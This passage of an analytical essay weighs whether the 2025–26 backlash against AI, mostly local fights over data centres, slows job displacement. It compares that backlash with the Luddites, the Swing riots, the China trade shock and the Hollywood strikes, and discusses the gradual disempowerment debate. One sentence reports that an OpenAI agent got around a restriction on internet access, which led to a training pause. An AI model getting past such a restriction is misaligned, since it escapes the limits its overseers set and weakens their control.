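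The conditions also differ in how long they last. A farm cannot move, but fear of a crowd fades once a government is secure again. Whether an employer still needs the resisters depends partly on the technology they are resisting. A port with semi-automated cranes still stops when its workers walk out. A fully automated terminal might keep unloading ships for a while during a strike, so a union that allowed one would lose some of its power to bargain over the next. This may be why the dockworkers made concessions on semi-automation but not on full automation. Hollywood's actors similarly protected their leverage by barring studios from using digital replicas to do work covered by a strike.

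## What the backlash against AI has slowed so far

The backlash against AI in the United States grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, before the technology had taken many jobs. That timing looks good, since earlier delays protect more work. Opponents have had most success against data centres, which house the servers that AI systems run on. But a town that keeps out a data centre protects few of its own jobs, because the servers may do the work of clerks a thousand miles away, and it may lose some construction jobs.

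### What people object to

Most of the rise in Americans' concern about AI came before the fights over data centre construction. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) puts concern at 37 percent in 2021 and 50 percent in 2025. techtrenches.dev, a software manager's blog, cites a Pew survey from June 2026 in which 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

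Opinion on data centres changed much faster. In polls by Change Research, support for building them locally fell from 51 percent in March 2025 to about 25 percent in April 2026, while opposition rose from 26 to 65 percent.

A Gallup poll from May 2026, which Alberto also summarises, asked people why they supported or opposed a data centre in their area. Of the 71 percent who opposed one, about half mentioned its use of resources such as water and energy. Roughly a fifth mentioned quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic worries. Jobs came up more among supporters, 55 percent of whom gave them as a reason to build.

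People do fear losing work to AI. Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, lists job losses as a concern alongside harm to children and the cost of data centres, and mentions petrol bombs thrown at executives' homes. But residents can vote on a zoning rule and not on the software an employer buys, so some may be opposing the part of the industry they can influence, much as some workers threatened by robots voted for tariffs.

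People's reasons for opposing data centers affect how long the pressure will last. A developer who pays for his own power plant and recycles his water has answered the most common objections, but his servers can still be used to replace just as many workers.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition to data centers. By its count, opponents blocked or delayed 48 projects in 2025. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* values them at $156 billion, though it also gives a figure of $152 billion. The valuation includes only projects whose value is public. Its *Q1 2026* adds at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in three months.

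The next quarter was quieter. Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion from April to June (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The number of opposition groups also almost stopped growing. It had risen from 396 to 833 in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026), but Tom's Hardware counted only 843 in the second. Developers may have begun to avoid places where they expected a fight, or the first quarter may have included a few very large projects.

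Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, reports that 10a Labs, which does research for AI companies, funds Data Center Watch's count. Data Center Watch sells its detailed project lists, so it has some commercial reason to make opposition look important. But it is open about the limits of its method. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, warns that blaming delays on opposition alone oversimplifies them, because power supply, regulation and the market also matter.

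That report covers the period up to March 2025 and lists each project. In it, a project is "blocked" if the authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to opposition. A project is "delayed" if opposition or a regulatory problem has disrupted its timetable but the developer is still seeking approval.

Blocked projects were worth about $18 billion, and one $14 billion project near Phoenix, Arizona, made up more than three quarters of that. Its developer, Tract, withdrew in May 2024 after residents objected to the height of the buildings and the noise. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project in the same area, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby site as a separate project, so the first one stayed on the blocked list. Another developer, DC Blox, gave up a $500 million project in Virginia and replaced it with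 a building about a third the size on the same site.

The "delayed" list includes projects that had already won the main vote. Powhatan County in Virginia approved a $3 billion data centre by three votes to two in October 2024, but the project stayed on the list because it needed a substation and power lines that opponents could still fight. A $165 million project in Fairfax County, also in Virginia, was delayed almost two years, from an indefinite deferral in November 2022 to its first approval in September 2024. Three lawsuits were holding up a development in Prince William County that accounted for more than half of the $46 billion in delayed projects.

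So opponents often delay a project or move it a few miles, and the headline totals are a poor measure of how many servers they have kept from running. The 2026 count may include more outright cancellations. Entrepreneur reports a record 20 in the first quarter, which would be about a quarter of the projects on Data Center Watch's list if both counts cover the same projects.

### Whether fewer data centres have opened

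Projects worth nearly $200 billion ran into opposition in the first half of 2026, and the largest operators expected to spend $745 billion over the whole year. Comparing the two figures can overstate how much opposition reduces spending, because a project's value covers several years of building and a developer who loses one site can spend the money on another.

Capacity figures are more useful. Analysts measure a data centre by the electricity it can draw, and a gigawatt is enough for about a million American homes. According to American Public Power Association (2026), the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that developers' disclosed plans in the United States grew from 93 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 241 at the end of 2025. Only a third of the 241 gigawatts was under active development. Developers added half as much in the last quarter as in the one before, which the consultancy attributed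 to long queues for grid connections.

Many planned projects are speculative and would fail even without protest. A separate count by the news service Heatmap, reported by Gizmodo, found local opposition to at least 99 of 770 planned projects, or 13 percent.

Data center construction also runs late for reasons other than backlash. According to the research firm Sightline Climate, 26 percent of the 110 projects due to open worldwide in 2025 were delayed (Latitude Media, 2026). *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports the firm's forecast that 30 to 50 percent of the 140 projects planned for 2026 would open late or not at all. Sightline blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as community opposition.

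Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports only nine recorded cancellations of data center projects by February. Nearly 6 gigawatts of capacity opened in 2025, and developers planned another 16 for 2026. If half of that slipped, 8 gigawatts would still open, about a third more than in 2025. The total could be lower, because builders had started work on only 5 gigawatts by February and a large site usually takes more than a year to power up after it gets its permits.

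None of this separates delays caused by protest from delays caused by shortages of power or electrical equipment. A year-long zoning dispute delays a project by a full year if the developer already has power and equipment, but it may not delay the project at all if the site has no power.

### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are on the ballot in 10 states tomorrow* (2026) reports that 28 of them would restrict development and 13 would make it easier. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted 40 results against development.

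Few of the votes were close. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) reports an average margin of 49 percentage points for restrictions, in both conservative and liberal towns. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, where developers had already started a project and local leaders persuaded voters that new restrictions would cost the town revenue.

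The legal effect is smaller than the margins suggest. All seven measures in Illinois were advisory. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that several of the new rules apply only to sites above 25 megawatts, or only for 180 days, and state law often protects projects with existing approvals. Some measures go much further. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts at least six complete bans. One Kansas community passed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, unless voters reverse it sooner.

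The towns that voted were not typical, since opponents often had to organise to get a measure on the ballot. In Sunbury, Ohio, residents collected signatures for a ban after the city offered Amazon large tax breaks for a $2 billion campus. *Data Centers Are on the Ballot* (Clark, 2026) reports that a city moratorium had put that campus on hold before anyone voted.

### State moratoriums and the next town

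In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York paused state permits for up to a year for data centres above 50 megawatts, the first statewide pause in the country. WTOP News' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) notes that New York had not attracted the largest data centres. One 500-megawatt project in Genesee County would probably have to wait, according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). A technology industry group said companies would invest elsewhere. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union complained that the pause destroyed good union jobs, so in the short run this backlash may have eliminated more jobs than it saved.

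Maine's legislature had passed its own moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have stopped a project in a town struggling after its mill closed. Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) reports that at least 21 Maine municipalities had passed similar restrictions.

A local ban on data centers slows the supply of computing only if developers run out of other places to build. An insurance company in Ohio can run its software on servers in Texas or Norway, often without noticing the difference. The Yorkshire croppers had the same problem, since their resistance could last only while other districts also kept the machines out.

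Opponents are closer to achieving that than any machine-breakers were, with groups in every state except Hawaii. They also copy one another quickly. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data centre across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). Independence County in Arkansas banned data centres until 2031 to protect its water, though nobody had proposed one. Even Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit and a pause in grid connections. If that pause lasted, it would probably matter more than New York's, because Texas is one of the main places where the industry is building.

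In August, Morgan Stanley told clients to assess political opposition as carefully as the supply of land, power or labour, according to Fortune (2026). After the November votes, Stephanie Aliaga of J.P. Morgan expected longer negotiations, higher costs and more delays. But she pointed out that earlier attempts to slow construction had been temporary or made little progress.

### Industry money and federal support

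Entrepreneur reports that AI companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections. The spending does not seem to have won much sympathy for data centres. The tracking firm AdImpact counted about $173 million of campaign advertising about data centres, nearly all of it negative. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after attacking Greg Abbott's support for data-centre tax breaks.

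It is unclear how many races the issue decided. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice for Congress, but about two thirds of those voters were Democrats, many of whom would have voted the same way regardless. Before the election, Data Center Watch had found little evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decided who won.

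President Trump has warned states against regulating the industry, but he can do little about zoning, because local authorities make most of those decisions. In September the House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for a bill encouraging state regulators to shield other customers from the cost of powering data centres, but it stalled in the Senate.

Nearly everyone in Congress could support that bill because it deals with electricity costs and doesn't limit the pace of construction. Virginia now makes operators pay for transmission lines that only they need. Developers are also making concessions on electricity costs. Meta agreed to buy 7 gigawatts of power for one site from Entergy Louisiana, and the utility claims the deal will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Such deals can leave a town better off, and they make the next data centre easier to approve, provided the extra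 cost does not make it unprofitable.

### Rules about jobs

Laws and contracts about employment have restricted AI less than zoning has. California's ban on letting AI alone decide to fire someone protects workers from a faulty or biased program, but a manager may still choose to replace them with software. A law against replacement would need something like minimum staffing or a tax on automated work, and employers would fight either much harder.

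Contracts can go further. The dockworkers' contract keeps fully automated terminals off the East Coast until 2030, and the Hollywood deals of 2026 make some uses of AI expensive. But only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. Most of the office workers whose tasks chatbots do best don't, so they have no union contract that could include such terms.

Some AI companies also slowed their own work in 2026, for different reasons. OpenAI said in September that it would pause training of its most capable models after one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access. Public anger may have made the company more cautious, but the immediate cause was a failure of its own safeguards, so any resulting delay in job losses should not be credited to voters or unions.

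### What has happened to jobs

Employers have kept adopting AI throughout the backlash. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms using it rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026. According to techtrenches.dev, Gallup found that 15 percent of workers used AI at work every day in 2026, up from 4 percent in 2023. These figures show no sign of a slowdown, though adoption might have grown faster without the backlash.

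The most-quoted figures on job losses come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and counts the cuts that employers announce. It counted 75,321 cuts in November, up from 43,994 in October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). According to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German market report, employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the November cuts and for 142,393 since January, about 21 percent of the year's total.

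Job cuts blamed on AI were up 160 percent from the same months of 2025, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial report. Those cuts still amount to fewer than one in a thousand American jobs. Announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41 percent over the same period, and unemployment was 4.1 percent in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

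These figures are a poor measure of displacement. An announced cut can be a vacancy the company never filled, and the company may never make the cut at all (CME Group, 2025). Companies also choose what reason to give, and Kate Fortmueller, who studies labour in film and television, told Newsweek that chief executives often seem to use AI as an excuse for cuts they want anyway. Some of the jobs cut because of AI also return. In survey data that techtrenches.dev cites, 32 percent of American hiring managers said they had cut a role mainly because of AI and later hired someone for the same or a similar role.

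The monthly figures vary too much to show whether the backlash has had any effect. Employers blamed AI for only 1,265 job cuts in October, the fewest of any month so far that year, and for more than sixteen times as many in November. As AI became unpopular, some companies may have preferred to blame the economy, which would make the backlash look more effective than it was. But the November increase came just after voters had rejected data centres in almost every place that voted on them. Many of the companies blaming AI that month were insurers and makers of consumer products, while earlier cuts had come mostly from technology firms. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to reduce its supply-chain staff by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

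Research on young workers is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on what companies announce. CFi.CN reports that studies have found no mass unemployment from AI so far, but that people early in their careers have suffered more than others. Whether AI is responsible is disputed. Economists at Goldman Sachs describe a labour market in which firms neither hire nor fire many people. Such a market is hardest on people looking for a first job, with or without AI. In a Gallup survey from April 2026, 42 percent of students studying for a bachelor's degree had reconsidered their main subject because of AI.

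The Goldman economists say that a wave of AI layoffs has not yet come. They expect displacement to have a larger effect after 2027 and warn that the full damage may appear only in a recession, when firms have often cut routine jobs permanently. Few economists expected many losses by now, so the small number so far is weak evidence that the backlash is working.

### From fewer servers to fewer job losses

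Opposition to data centres protects jobs only if it makes computing scarce or expensive enough that employers keep people they would otherwise replace. There is no good estimate of how strong that effect is. Cameron describes a scenario by Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek, for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, in which regulation and public distrust keep AI's effect on jobs manageable. The scenario does not calculate how much a given delay in construction would protect jobs.

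A rough calculation suggests the effect of opposition is small so far. If computing capacity doubles every year, and opposition makes a fifth of each year's new capacity open a year late, capacity would be about 10 percent lower than without the opposition. At that rate of growth, the industry would close the gap in about eight weeks. If the same fifth never opened anywhere, capacity would end up 20 percent lower, a delay of about four months. A fifth is probably too high, since Heatmap found opposition to 13 percent of planned projects, and many of those will still go ahead.

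Even a real shortage of computing might not protect many jobs. Suppose an AI system uses $6,000 of computing a year to do the work of a clerk who costs $60,000. If a shortage doubled the price of computing, the employer would still save $48,000 a year. People who use chatbots for fun would give them up long before the employer gave up the system. The owners of existing data centres would gain, because they could charge higher rents.

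The shortage would matter more if AI became able to do a large share of all office work, because there might not be enough servers to do it at any price. The shortage could also slow the training of new models, and so delay AI from taking on jobs it can't do now. Both effects would build up over years.

The data centres that opened in 2025 spent two or three years in planning, so most of those that towns rejected in 2026 would not have opened until about 2028 or 2029. By then, if Goldman Sachs is right, AI will be displacing more people. A few bans in small towns would make little difference even then, but a long pause in Texas or Virginia could delay far more capacity, unless developers built it abroad.

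## Does the record carry over to AI?

Past machines usually replaced people in one kind of work at a time. A farmer with a threshing machine still needed his labourers at harvest, and the government that sent soldiers against the Luddites still needed working people to pay taxes and serve in the army. If AI could eventually do most kinds of work, people who resisted it might have less bargaining power than farm labourers had in 1830.

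### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) state this worry most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because neither can run without people. People influence both deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. A government that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order.

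Gradual disempowerment is the loss of this influence as AI replaces people step by step. No AI system has to seize power or disobey anyone. Companies replace workers because their competitors do, and wages make up a shrinking share of national income. Governments then raise more of their money by taxing the profits from AI, so they lose less by neglecting their citizens. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which could make the change harder to notice or oppose.

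Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken for the same reasons. A union has less leverage if the employer can use AI instead of its members. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit to sway politicians and public opinion. A government with good enough AI surveillance could stop a protest before it had any effect. Legal limits on AI might help, but they would probably "serve mostly as stopgaps", because the more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may lose ground to one that doesn't.

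Winning compensation could even leave people weaker. If displaced workers voted in a guaranteed income paid for by taxes on AI, they would rely for their living on a government that no longer needed their work.

The usual comparison is with states that live on oil revenue and so need less from their citizens. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a hypothesis called the "intelligence curse", named after the "resource curse" that supposedly afflicts such states. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, concludes from the comparison that the tax must become law before governments lose their reason to pass it. But it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for the two Gulf states. Their rulers have shared a good deal of oil money while giving citizens little say. The comparison therefore gives more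 support to the fear that people will lose political power than to the fear that they will go hungry.

### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument has reinforcing loops, in which each loss of influence leads to the next, but no balancing ones. He thinks people who lose their work and influence would fight back, citing the Luddites, the Swing rioters and the Hollywood writers. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), which models how much automation benefits people, acknowledges a similar gap. Its model leaves out the political instability that inequality can cause, which can restrain further automation.

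Jedlička has found a weakness, because Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how much backlash could slow AI while people still have leverage. But they discuss strikes, votes and revolts, and explain why they expect each to become less effective. Jedlička gives no estimate either, and he concedes that the direct impact of the English riots was often short-lived. Resistance to AI is very likely, but that doesn't mean it would slow AI much.

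The AI researcher Tom Davidson is more optimistic for a different reason. His *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow change gives people time to understand the problem and respond, perhaps with AI's help. He also doubts that everyone would lose power, since some people would still own the AI systems and have strong reasons to stay in control. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI does what people intend is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

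A reply defending the paper, *Also very rough response*, points out that people can keep formal power after losing actual control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how it is spent. Another participant in that discussion objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France both resisted and were beheaded. Their resistance fits Jedlička's view that people notice when they are losing power and fight to keep it, although it failed in both cases.

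Whether AI systems or a few hundred owners end up in charge matters less for backlash than for most other questions, because in either case office workers who have lost their jobs can't threaten to strike.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes this loss of leverage central to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He thinks people's influence comes from what they could do if the government ignored them, including striking, voting, rebelling and not being there to do the work. He doubts that it comes from paying taxes. He expects AI to erode all of these sources of leverage. He also thinks that preventing companies from using AI would be much harder than preventing laboratories from developing it, because the rules would have to apply almost everywhere.

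Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post about the paper, asked whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad at all. The aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. The comparison is reassuring only if people who lose their influence keep enough income and legal protection to live well, as most British aristocrats did.

### Reasons to expect a stronger backlash

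AI threatens many occupations at once, including some whose workers are well educated. Jedlička suggests that skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of new technology. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, cites early evidence that non-routine mental work, like routine mental work, is exposed to AI. Many people who do non-routine mental work have money and know how to deal with lawyers and politicians, which most machine-breakers did not.

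Skill and organisation helped in the past. The croppers' union probably held back shearing frames for years before the Luddite attacks, and Hollywood's writers and actors won terms that effects artists did not. But workers under threat at the same time do not automatically help one another. Croppers, knitters and weavers all rose as Luddites in the same slump, yet each trade mostly fought the machines used in its own work. Most office workers today have no union even within their own occupation.

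Money may not be enough to calm them. Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and found that a fifth of workers would stay in their jobs even if offered a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary. People who valued their work for its purpose, companionship or status also reacted more strongly than others when they expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, and became more likely to see the political system as rigged. But a majority would quit if the guaranteed income matched their pay, and people who thought AI likely to take their job would quit for slightly less. Jacobs can't tell which of these two attitudes causes the other, but the threat of AI may make some people resigned rather than angry.

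Unlike the labourers of 1830, nearly every adult whose job is at risk in a democracy today can vote. Kulveit and colleagues count elections among the most visible ways people steer the state. The China trade shock is a discouraging precedent, because displaced factory workers could vote and eventually got tariffs, but the tariffs brought no measurable gain in jobs. AI could produce a faster political response if it eliminated jobs in most regions at once, because politicians could not treat the losses as a local problem. But they might still choose a popular policy that saves few jobs.

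People may also be readier to blame AI than they were to blame robots. Workers hurt by robots often voted against trade and immigration instead. Jedlička points out that who the public blames for layoffs can matter more than the real cause. Some companies may already be blaming AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, so AI could attract more anger than its effect on jobs justifies. The Swing rioters, however, could see and break the machines that had taken their work, whereas office workers who vote against a data centre can't stop the software that replaced them from running elsewhere.

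Opposition to AI has also started early. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval caused by people's expectation of very powerful AI, whether or not it has arrived. Starting early helped the Yorkshire croppers, whose resistance achieved most while shearing frames were still rare. Hollywood's writers started even earlier, but that will help them only if their contract terms still hold once AI can do their work. Both the writers' and the actors' contracts expire in 2030.

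### Reasons to expect a weaker one

Workers need time to organise a backlash, and AI may leave them little. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that the industrial revolution unfolded over decades, while AI could replace people far more quickly. Kulveit and colleagues explain that a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, while a person needs years of training. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI platforms can change hiring and pay faster than workers can organise a response.

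The China shock fits this argument well, because most of the growth in imports came long before the broad tariffs. But slower displacement did not guarantee successful resistance. The power loom took decades to replace hand weavers, and they still failed to stop it. Companies also adopt software more slowly than they can copy it, because they first have to reorganise the work and check the results.

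Employers may also find it hard to hold back from automating, even when they want to. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes an economy in which displaced workers are also customers, so each company's layoffs reduce sales for all the others. Every company would be better off if they all automated less, but each does better by automating whatever the rest do, so no voluntary agreement between them can last. Nottingham's hosiers had this problem in 1811, when they agreed on better prices for the knitters and other hosiers undercut them.

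A rule that binds every employer, like the East Coast dockworkers' ban on full automation, can keep employers out of this trap. If the model is right, some owners should welcome such a rule, because without it they lose customers when workers are laid off. They would still oppose a rule that their foreign competitors could ignore.

This is why Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI would need international agreement. Earlier attempts to restrict machines in one place had mixed results. Norwich could lose cloth-making to Yorkshire, but a Wiltshire farmer couldn't get his wheat threshed more cheaply by sending it to another county. AI is likely to divide jobs in a similar way. An insurer can process claims on servers abroad, whereas a hospital needs nurses in the building. Jedlička expects the European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, to absorb AI differently from the United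 States. Those protections would give Europeans more time, but they could also give employers a reason to do the work elsewhere.

Governments that fear falling behind their rivals have a further reason to resist backlash. Kulveit and colleagues expect military and economic competition to push states towards AI even if their citizens dislike it. Britain's defence of its machines in 1812 fits that prediction, but the surrender of Troyes in 1789 does not, since France was then trying to catch up with English industry. A government may put its immediate survival ahead of long-term competition with a rival.

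The most serious reason to expect a weaker backlash is that AI could replace the strikers themselves. In 1830, farmers gave in to men they would need again at harvest. The owners of the large Yorkshire mills needed fewer croppers each year and held out. Kulveit and colleagues and Mowshowitz both expect AI to put most employers in the same position as those mill owners.

### A brake that weakens as jobs disappear

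The earlier loop model left this problem out, because it assumed that backlash would keep growing as more people lost their jobs. We can add it with one change. The numbers are again illustrative and describe no real industry. As before, A is the share of jobs the machine has taken, B is the strength of backlash, and displacement stops when B reaches 1:

dA/dt = rA(1 − A)(1 − B)

Suppose backlash now needs both grievance and leverage. Grievance grows with the share of people displaced, A. Leverage depends on the share still in work, 1 − A, because only they can strike. Backlash therefore moves towards the product of the two:

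dB/dt = (kA(1 − A) − B)/T

Here k is how strongly people react, and T is the lag in years.

Backlash moves towards a level of kA(1 − A), where A is the share of jobs lost to the machine. A(1 − A) is only 0.09 when 10 percent of jobs have gone, because few people have a grievance, and it is just as low at 90 percent, because few people still have a job to walk out of. It peaks at 0.25 when half the jobs have gone, so the level is never higher than k/4. If k is below 4, displacement slows but never stops. With k at 3 and a quick response, backlash cuts the speed of displacement by three quarters at the halfway point, then fades as more jobs disappear.

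If k is 5, backlash can stop the machine only while displacement is between about 28 and 72 percent. A quick response stops it at about 28 percent. If displacement passes 72 percent before B reaches 1, people no longer have enough leverage to stop the machine, and it goes on to take every job.

A slow response can miss that range. Suppose r is 0.5 a year and the machine starts with 1 percent of the jobs. With a lag of five years, displacement stops after about 15 years, at around 45 percent. With a lag of ten years, displacement passes 72 percent after about 16.5 years, when backlash is only about three quarters as strong as it needs to be.

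Doubling the speed of the technology is as harmful as doubling the lag. If r is 1 instead of 0.5, even a five-year lag is too long, and displacement passes 72 percent in a little over eight years. A union or government that responds fast enough to stop a slow technology could therefore fail completely against a faster one, even if people are just as angry.

The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because people without jobs can still vote and riot. Many of the men who broke threshing machines were short of work. If people without jobs can still push a government to act, part of the backlash keeps growing as displacement does, and it could stop the technology even after strikes have become useless.

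Kulveit and colleagues and Mowshowitz would reply that votes and riots also become less effective once a government can police people with machines and do without their taxes. There is no direct historical test of this, because every government so far has needed people to keep order. Even oil states need people to produce the oil, and strikes by Iranian oil workers in 1978 helped bring down the shah.

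The record is therefore a better guide to the next few years, when AI does some tasks and employers still need people for the rest, than to a time when AI can do nearly everything. Until then, the usual obstacles are late action, poorly chosen targets and work that employers can move elsewhere. Later, people may also lack the leverage to act at all, so rules they win early could matter more than they did for the croppers or the farm labourers.

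### The four episodes and AI compared

The estimates of slowing below are rough, and the last row covers only the United States up to November 2026.

| Episode | Target | Response lag | Channel | Could the work move? | Estimated slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Wide frames, shearing frames and power looms | Little for the croppers' union; one to three years for the attacks | Sabotage, threats and petitions | Yes | About five years for shearing frames, mostly before 1812; less than a year for power looms; a few months at most for wide frames |
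| Swing riots | Threshing machines | About 20 years after adoption picked up, with smaller attacks from 1816 | Machine-breaking, arson and threats | No | Five to ten years where rioters destroyed most machines; less for England as a whole |
| China trade shock | Chinese imports | About eight years after the surge levelled off | Votes and tariffs | Yes | No clear gain in jobs |
| Hollywood strikes | AI-written scripts and digital copies of actors | None; the unions acted before most of the losses they feared | Strikes and contracts | Partly, to producers outside the contracts | Very few writing jobs saved; possibly some days of work for extras |
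| Backlash against AI | Mainly data centres | None so far; it began before mass job losses | Local votes, permits and some contracts | Yes | Probably no more than two to four months of growth in computing capacity; no visible effect on jobs |
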